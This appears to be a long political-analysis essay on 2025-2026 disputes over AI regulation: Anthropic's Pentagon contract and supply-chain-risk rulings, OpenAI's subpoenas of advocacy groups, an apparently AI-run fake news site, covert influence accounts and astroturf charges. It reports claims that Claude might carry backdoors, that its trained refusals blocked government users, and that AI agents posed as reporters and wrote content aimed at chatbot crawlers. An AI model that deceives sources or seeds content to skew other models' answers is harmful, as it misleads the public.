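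The thresholds in SB 53 weaken this argument considerably. The law's main duties apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Decoder reports that Amodei cited the revenue threshold in his reply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all well above that threshold. A typical start-up is far below it, and one that grew past it would have more than $500 million a year in revenue to help pay for compliance. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published safety policies, so the law gives Anthropic little advantage over its main competitors. Start-ups might still pay higher prices for the models they build on, but publishing a safety protocol costs little compared with training a model.

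Anthropic was also not "principally responsible" for the state laws. Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, and Anthropic had helped to weaken his earlier bill, SB 1047. Many others joined Anthropic in opposing the ten-year ban on state regulation, which the Senate removed from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known paper on AI accidents, in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. This is decent evidence against the claim that the company stirs up fear as a business strategy, because it suggests the worry came before the business, but it does not show that Anthropic's policy positions are free of self-interest.

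Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, this time about licensing. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he accused Amodei of wanting an AI version of the state offices that issue driving licences, and called the idea "hubristic". Anthropic disputed this account of Amodei's remarks.

The capture argument is much stronger against licensing than against SB 53, because a company can keep selling its product if it only has to publish a protocol, but has to wait if it needs a licence. Large developers have the money to wait, and they employ people whose expertise the regulator would need. Open-source developers might never get a licence, because they cannot control the copies of their models. If the law also required outside testing, it would bring work to evaluators such as METR, which already has ties to Anthropic. How far a licensing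 law would protect established companies depends on who needs a licence, how quickly officials must decide, and whether a rejected applicant can appeal. But Sacks is a venture capitalist, and start-up investors gain from lighter rules.

### The Pentagon's demand

While Sacks was attacking Anthropic, the government was one of its customers. Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of it undisputed, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The company obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

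Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei explained in a series of emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also wrote that Anthropic believed AI had changed what was possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Amodei offered several times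 to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

The department had serious reasons to refuse. Congress, the courts and elected officials decide what the American military may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits takes over a small part of that decision. Commanders also need to know in advance whether a tool will be available. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin noted that this was an offer to relax the limits, but it is hard to imagine an officer making that call in the middle of an operation. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services, so the new rule was not aimed at Anthropic alone.

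The two sides therefore disagreed about whether obeying the law is enough when the law predates the technology. Reasonable people can take either view, and neither is especially left-wing or right-wing. Many conservatives also dislike mass government surveillance of Americans.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not say the model was unsafe or insecure. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the military must keep out a supply-chain risk, but invoking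 the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to the military.

### The ban and the label

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The following afternoon, before the deadline passed, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that the United States would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights. He called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X, accusing the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", which he also called "defective altruism". He announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial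 dealings with Anthropic.

The measures against Anthropic went far beyond ending a contract. In full, they would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from buying Claude to answer customer emails. The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies began removing Claude within days. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department.

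Hardly anything in the dispute supports the label "radical left". Anthropic had accepted nearly every military use the department asked for, including cyberattacks, and its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Hegseth had called the same concerns understandable three days before he called the company's conduct a betrayal. The label fits Anthropic's staff somewhat better than its demands. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that White House officials and their allies think the company employs too many Biden-era liberals. Anthropic also gives money to political groups that favour AI regulation. These are reasons for a Republican to distrust Anthropic's lobbying, but they are irrelevant to whether Claude can distinguish soldiers from civilians.

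Amodei also described the quarrel in political terms. In an internal memo that a news site published in March, he told employees that the department disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, because it supported AI regulation, and because it had kept to its limits. He dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". The memo became public after the designation, so its publication cannot have caused the designation, but the government later cited the memo in court.

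### The security case

The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". If that were true, the department would have been right to remove Claude at once, regardless of politics.

The evidence for the government's back-door argument is weak. Anthropic showed that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the department was running it, and the government did not rebut this. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the department tests each replacement before approving it. By the summer the government had largely abandoned the argument. It also conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot fully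 inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

Michael's memorandum gave another example of what he considered untrustworthy behaviour. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a software contractor how the military was using Claude. A commander could reasonably worry about a supplier having second thoughts during a mission. But Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company had no objection.

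Officials also kept dealing with Anthropic as if they trusted it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and briefed several agencies on it before releasing it outside the company. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. News outlets reported at about the same time that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. The personal relationship did not improve as much. A White House official told Curi and Caputo that when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

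### The ruling in California

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. The first, a 2010 procurement provision, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic sued in California over the use of this provision and over the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" and adds the broader phrase "otherwise manipulate". Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

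Lin suspended the California measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She did not question the department's right to choose its suppliers, but she concluded that the administration had wanted to make a public example of a critic. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for what they say. She also found that Anthropic had been entitled to a hearing before being penalized, that it did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a risk, and that the decision was arbitrary. Anthropic lost one significant claim, that Trump had exceeded the powers of his office.

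Lin drew most of her evidence on motive from the officials' own words. Michael had written that the risk rose as Anthropic engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had complained of arrogance, rhetoric and ideology. The company's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security threat, and Lin noted in her order that nobody raised the possibility of a designation until the argument had become public. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without going public. Lin did not believe this, partly because the government's lawyers now said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract said. That fear implies that signing on 27 February would not have solved the problem.

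A week later, the government told the D.C. Circuit that her decision did not affect the other designation because the two were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

### The appeal in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while the case went on. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that Hegseth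 was legally required to look for less intrusive measures, and that a department can simply stop buying a product it dislikes.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pointed to the restrictions that Anthropic openly trains into Claude, a plainer reason for concern than secret back doors. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over the overseas operation had then left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

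This is the better security argument, but it gives no obvious reason to single out one company. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Claude's ordinary commercial version when it encountered the refusal that the government cited repeatedly in California, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Other leading developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so a military that cannot tolerate refusals has a reason to test every model carefully.

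Much of the case depended on two verbs in the 2018 act, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that "manipulate" can mean simply to control and "deny" simply to refuse, so the company's motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. She thought Congress had been concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and warned that on the majority's reading a contractor becomes a security risk just by being willing and able to enforce its contract. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, raises the same concern for any firm that sells software to the Pentagon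 under a licence with limits. CCIA had joined a brief on Anthropic's side.

The two courts differ most sharply over free speech. Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he saw no connection between the campaigning and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints his argument. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the department gave it a large contract anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay about the dangers of AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. The department acted only when Anthropic rejected a term the department considered essential. Henderson did not reach the question because, in her view, the 2018 act did not authorise the exclusion.

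The evidence partly supports each judge. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term, which supports Katsas. Lin's point that the restrictions were two years old is weaker because the department's policy had changed in January. But a failed negotiation explains why Anthropic lost its military work much better than it explains why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it for unrelated business. Lin considered those broader penalties and the D.C. Circuit did not, so the two courts were partly judging different acts. On the available evidence, Anthropic probably lost the contract because of its refusal, and its public defiance probably explains much of the broader punishment.

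The judges did not divide neatly by party. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and the judge who joined him, Neomi Rao, but George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson. The outside groups that filed briefs divided even less along party lines. Anthropic had support from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Chamber of Progress, which had fought SB 1047, and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, also supported it. The only outside brief for the government came from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. In Congress, a defence bill included language to stop the Pentagon from designating an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch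 from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The majority had held that prompt notice afterwards was enough. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The court had not decided by mid-November, which left the Pentagon free to keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 act.

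### Critics on both sides

By the autumn of 2026, Trump's allies had made Amodei the public face of AI "doomerism", and a memo circulating in the White House named him as a builder of the effective altruism network. Other technology leaders were giving similar warnings by then. Curi and Caputo note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all called for slower AI development after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems.

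In November Amodei proposed a law in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require the leading developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a dangerous training run. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei did not ask for a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

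Sacks had a better argument this time than he had against SB 53. Officials who can block a training run have a lot of discretion, which a well-connected company might turn against a competitor. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It would most hurt the company with the strongest model, often Anthropic, because rivals could use those months to catch up. The support of Altman, Hassabis and Musk for a slowdown suggests that they did not see it as a plot against them. Their support doesn't show whether the largest companies would all benefit at the expense of smaller ones.

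Later that month Anthropic came under attack from within the safety field. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns against AI that can improve itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its February 2026 decision to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally if the risks grew too high. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

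The timing was clearly meant to hurt Anthropic, but the criticism passes the main tests of fair scrutiny. The company did drop the commitments, and a developer's promises about when it will stop bear directly on whether people should trust it with dangerous technology. Anthropic usually defends itself by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the front. That may be right, but a company can use the same reasoning to justify almost any increase in speed.

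The complaint is also not partisan. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic for keeping two limits, while the statement's organisers attacked it for another that it gave up in the same month. Some signers were accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They presumably do not want Anthropic to pause, and may have signed because they consider it hypocritical.

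## Subpoenas, anonymous accounts and exposés aimed at advocacy groups

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Most groups that campaign for AI laws are tiny compared with Anthropic, which had the money to sue the government in two courts at once. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors how the leading AI companies behave, had one employee when OpenAI subpoenaed it in August 2025. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* that the employee, founder Tyler Johnston, learned of the subpoena when a roommate messaged to say a man was at the door with legal documents. The group had already published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed since it was an obscure nonprofit.

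Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, was suing the company for abandoning its charitable mission, and OpenAI used the case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence, and the parties to a lawsuit can send one to people outside the case. Particle News reports that the subpoenas asked for information about donors and for all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into a bid for OpenAI. Six of the groups were not involved in the lawsuit, and the seventh had filed a supporting brief but denied any contact with Musk.

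OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, an advocacy group that had lobbied for California's SB 53, and separately subpoenaed its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Calvin later said that a sheriff's deputy knocked as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner (quoted by TheZvi in *OpenAI #15*). OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, and Calvin replied that there weren't any. He also said that the demands covered his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. The legislature was still considering SB 53 at the time, and Calvin waited until Governor Newsom had signed it to tell the full story.

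Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine. According to The Decoder, he said that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case, that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, and that sheriffs often deliver such papers. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on how to fit it with other standards. Kwon was also suspicious because several groups, some of them newly formed by his account, had started campaigns supporting Musk's position.

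OpenAI had reason to ask whether Musk, who was suing it and ran a rival AI company, was also paying for public campaigns against it. If an advocacy group had secretly taken a competitor's money, people reading its reports ought to know. But OpenAI could have asked each group whether Musk had given it money or instructions, and most could have answered in a page. Instead it demanded all of the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers. Johnston said the request extended to every former OpenAI employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to. Such a list would reveal far more about who had been helping OpenAI's critics than about Musk's money.

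The Midas Project, Encode and the San Francisco Foundation all denied that Musk had funded them. Kwon defended the subpoenas by citing Encode's position in the lawsuit and the timing of the campaigns, but he did not cite any payment. Some of the groups said insurers had refused to cover them and the legal work had slowed them down. Several OpenAI employees objected in public. Joshua Achiam, then the company's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so was possibly a risk to his career. SB 53 still became law, and OpenAI completed its restructuring that October despite the campaigns.

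None of this was partisan in the usual sense. OpenAI suspected the groups of working for Musk, who had spent heavily to elect Donald Trump. Within a year, other opponents were describing safety groups as fronts for Dustin Moskovitz, who gives to Democrats.

### A news site with no reporters

In April 2026 Calvin received an email from "Michael Chen", who claimed to be a reporter for the news site The Wire by Acutus and wanted a comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. The email gave the full title of the coming article, which was unusual, and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded it to Johnston, who investigated the site for Model Republic, the Midas Project's publication. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen almost certainly did not exist and that Acutus probably had no human reporters at all.

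Johnston has a stake in these disputes. He leads a watchdog that campaigns against some of OpenAI's conduct and that Tom's Hardware describes as an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI had subpoenaed him eight months earlier, and he says that an anonymous account run by the same political network had been attacking him personally. A reader commented under his article that Model Republic should say more about who runs and funds it, a fair request since it exposes other people's hidden funders. Given Johnston's stake, it is sensible to rely most on evidence that others can check.

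Johnston ran all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, which classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly so, and three articles as human work. Detectors make mistakes, so this result would not be enough by itself. But the site's code, which any visitor's browser downloads, included an editing form with a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", a box for background information "for the AI to use", and fields for an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent". The site also exposed internal records showing that an automated reviewer checked each article, and that publication typically came 10 seconds after someone dealt with the last problem it had flagged. The site published 42 articles that the reviewer still marked as needing revision.

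This leaves little doubt that AI produced most of the articles. The claim that Chen was an AI agent is an inference, though a good one, since Johnston could find no trace of such a reporter and the code described software that conducts interviews. At least one person, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, seems to have answered such a request in good faith. He gave Acutus his views on hiring people for their skills, then described it online as the work of independent journalists. The article appeared eight days before a bill on the subject reached the House floor.

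Acutus paid particular attention to people who warn about AI. "Chen" also contacted PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a February email requesting a response to an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". That spring, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), industry insiders, including OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the incendiary language of "doomers". Acutus quickly condemned PauseAI after the attack and presented safety campaigning as "anti-technology extremism".

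Reporters can fairly ask whether talk of human extinction could push someone towards violence, but to blame a particular group they need evidence about what the attacker read and believed. Acutus had better grounds for its article about John Sherman, a safety advocate and former broadcast journalist. Sherman had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI, and that remark deserved criticism. But Acutus also listed the clients of his unrelated video business and reported that it had asked each one whether they would keep working with him. Contacting them obviously threatened Sherman's income.

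### Who was behind Acutus

Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) notes that the site's most direct tie is to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus, and Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. Hynes lives in New Hampshire, a state that Acutus covered surprisingly often. The site quoted him as an expert without mentioning any connection, and it ran articles that suited his clients. In January, for example, it attacked the companies that manage prescription drug benefits, ten days before Trump signed a law to reform them. Its internal log listed statements from the drug makers' trade association, a Novus client that had lobbied for the law. Any one of these facts could be a coincidence, but together they make it likely that Novus ran the site or worked closely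 with whoever did.

Novus is connected to the AI industry through Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm that Novus's website lists as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future, a $125 million super PAC that fights AI regulation and gets most of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* separately reports on the close ties between Targeted Victory and the super PAC. Both connections are well supported, but Novus could have done any work on Acutus for another client. Only about 15% of Acutus's articles were about AI, and many of the rest favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency businesses, estate agents or Republican candidates for the Senate. Johnston qualified his own account with "if I'm right", and Futurism's *Pressing Matter*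 called the links "not a smoking gun".

Leading the Future's own response is stronger evidence of the connection than anything in the code. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, quotes a statement in which the super PAC denied using Acutus or knowing about it before Johnston's article. The super PAC said that an outside vendor had apparently used the platform "without our knowledge", and that it had stopped working with the vendor. So a vendor for the super PAC probably did use Acutus. Nobody has shown that the super PAC's leaders requested the articles or knew how the vendor produced them.

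Johnston's headline goes further and calls Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC". OpenAI says that it has given the group no money or other support, that Brockman donates in a personal capacity, and that the company does not direct the group's work. But Lehane told *Wired* that he had helped set it up, though he said he was no longer involved in its daily operations. Obsolete also reports that Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's sister organisation, Build American AI, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter. OpenAI continued to deny this. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, says that congressional offices routinely treat the super PAC's wishes as OpenAI's. Because one of OpenAI's leaders funds the group and another helped create it, many people in Washington are not convinced that the company is separate from it, but these ties don't prove that OpenAI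 paid for Acutus.

Hardly anyone seems to have read Acutus, judging by those four posts. But the site gave AI companies' web crawlers broad permission to collect its articles, and it included files written for chatbots to read. Its operators may have cared less about human readers than about what chatbots would later tell people who asked about PauseAI. There is no evidence on whether the site affected chatbots' answers.

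### The accounts on both sides

Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers online influencers, first learned about Build American AI's methods when it tried to recruit her. In May 2026 she reported in *Wired* that a marketing agency working for the group was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. In June, Lorenz and Johnston published an investigation of anonymous accounts on X that they traced to people working for the same network. One account, "Doomers are dumb", mocked safety advocates, while another, "John Doomer", pretended to be one.

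Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, the account "John Doomer" answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911". It compared Altman to a caterpillar that wears the dismembered bodies of its victims, and predicted an AI apocalypse within a year. It boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog the ventilation in their data centres. Anyone who took these posts at face value would have thought worse of the safety movement.

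To show that an AI company paid for this, an investigator would have to establish several things, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The link between Build American AI and the super PAC Leading the Future is the easiest to establish, because Build American AI is openly the super PAC's advocacy arm. The money from Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz is also well documented.

The link between the accounts and the super PAC's contractors matters most, but the evidence for it is weaker. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes the accounts as "tied to people connected to" the super PAC, which could mean a contractor was paid to write the posts or an associate wrote them for fun. The group also says that almost nobody amplified the content except people affiliated with the super PAC, including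 one of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon. This is useful circumstantial evidence, since unknown accounts don't usually attract political professionals. But people share posts they did not pay for, and someone who shared a joke about doomers may not have seen the content with the assault rifle.

The evidence is weakest on what the contractors' employers intended. Even if a contractor wrote every post, the super PAC's leaders may not have approved the posts or known about them, as they said about Acutus. A second incident within two months makes that explanation harder to accept, because a group that had just dismissed one vendor for deceptive work had good reason to check on the others. But it does not prove that anyone in charge ordered the posts.

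The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies and opposes the super PAC, leaves out these distinctions in its headline. It also says in one place that OpenAI and Palantir fund the super PAC and in another, accurately, that their executives do. The phrase "calls for violence" is also doubtful. The rifle post is menacing, but "we don't call 911" is a slogan that American gun owners put on signs to warn off burglars. Some readers may have taken the account for a parody. Nobody has produced evidence that Altman's attacker saw it.

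Figures associated with the super PAC blamed inflammatory language for the attack on Altman, while people in their own network were apparently publishing such language under a false identity. A parody would be legitimate political speech if readers knew who was behind it. If the attribution is right, the network fabricated the extremism it complained about, which makes this a clearer smear than anything Acutus published.

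Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote a series of articles, some defending chip sales to China and others attacking AI "doomers." Most of the posts did not disclose any payment, but one did and named Build American AI. That disclosure is stronger evidence of who paid than any resemblance between accounts, though only for the campaign it belonged to. Other campaigns in the series were connected to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to a Trump AI adviser.

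### Humans First and the charge of astroturf

Safety advocates have also been accused of running a fake popular movement. In November 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported David Sacks's claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it was responsible for Americans' distrust of AI. The amount is not absurd, given how much Coefficient Giving alone has committed to the field. But much of that money paid for research, and research grants are unlikely to explain why office workers fear losing their jobs to chatbots.

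The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* argued in 2026 that Humans First was a front through which effective altruists had infiltrated the right. The group, which calls itself a nonpartisan social movement and holds town halls on AI, had recruited Joe Allen, a correspondent for *War Room*, the programme of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Sacks shared a similar article by Jordan Schachtel, who writes The Dossier, and called Humans First a "censorship power play".

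The Dossier's best evidence concerns the founders. It reports that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated Humans First in California while working at the Center for AI Safety, and set up a lobbying arm two months later. The group's website did not mention them. Zhang co-founded the Center for AI Safety, so one of its senior figures was involved. The Dossier also says that nearly all the people on the group's early Instagram page were staff of organisations aligned with effective altruism. If so, professional advocates started Humans First and then sought a popular following, which a conservative legislator who met its representatives would reasonably want to know.

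The claims about money are weaker. The Dossier says that the Center for AI Safety received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. That is plausible, since the funder's public records include general support grants to the centre of $5.16 million in 2022 and about $4 million in 2023. But those grants came well before Humans First existed, and The Dossier identifies no grant from Coefficient Giving to Humans First itself. The centre may have helped indirectly, for example by paying the founders' salaries while they set up the group, but The Dossier offers no evidence of that. Its subheading, which describes the movement as "funded by pro-censorship billionaires", therefore claims more than the article supports.

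The Dossier also calls the Future of Life Institute "EA-funded". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had invited Allen to a private meeting in Manhattan and then to a conference in New Orleans in January 2026. About 90 political and civic leaders worked on a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" at the conference. The institute has links to effective altruism, but according to its published accounts, its largest gift by far was cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, in 2021. "EA-funded" suggests Moskovitz rather than Buterin to a reader who has just learned about Moskovitz's grants.

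The accusation of censorship has the least support. According to The Dossier itself, Humans First wants state laws such as an AI bill of rights and a check on the influence of large AI companies. Schachtel quotes no proposal to restrict what AI systems may say. He argues that such groups call content "harmful" when it offends the left, so their safety rules would do the same. Senator Cruz similarly conflated AI safety with speech restrictions in 2024. A law could restrict speech in the name of safety, and conservatives have reason to read any bill closely, but evidence of such restrictions would have to come from the bill's text.

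The declaration's signers also cast doubt on the theory that effective altruists fooled the right. They included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the AFL-CIO (the largest American federation of trade unions) and the Progressive Democrats of America. The Dossier accepts that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI may be genuine and come from years of commentary on Silicon Valley's power. It objects that the organisers "harvested" views the two men already held. Most political coalitions start that way. Early Instagram photographs cannot show that the people who later came to town halls were fake supporters.

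One member of Humans First, a conservative effective altruist, publicly called Sacks's description a misrepresentation and urged others to resist it. The reply confirms that the group includes effective altruists, but it also shows that not all effective altruists belong to the "EA left."

Sacks also had a political interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he had launched his own AI super PAC by April 2026. Conservatives who oppose the AI industry are a particular problem for a Republican who supports it, because they make it harder to present regulation as a left-wing cause. Telling Republican voters that Bannon's allies are working for Democratic billionaires gives them a partisan reason to ignore an argument they might otherwise accept from their own side.

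Some of the groups that make this charge are open to it themselves. Build American AI has boasted of almost a million "grassroots" supporters, but Johnston says it built that list through extensive paid advertising. People who clicked on an advertisement may sincerely agree with it, just as people who attended a Humans First meeting may sincerely fear AI. Both groups' organisers should still say who they are and who pays them. The Dossier's article would have been much weaker if Humans First had named its founders and their employer on its website from the start.

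## The September 2026 campaign against effective altruism

### From a resignation to a slogan

Until September 2026, mostly investors, campaign groups and writers blamed effective altruists for the public's fear of AI, although Hegseth had used the movement's name to attack Anthropic in February. Then a researcher's resignation brought the fear to a very large audience. Within a week, the president called the fear a hoax, and a Pentagon account contrasted effective altruism with "Americanism".

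Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that some people who build AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, and that his posts were not a "marketing stunt". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, reports that his seven posts received 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. One person can account for several views, so fewer people than that saw the posts.

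Other researchers had left AI companies over safety, but this time senior people at the company publicly agreed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." On Wednesday Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, endorsed Coxon's concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast suggested that week that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI.

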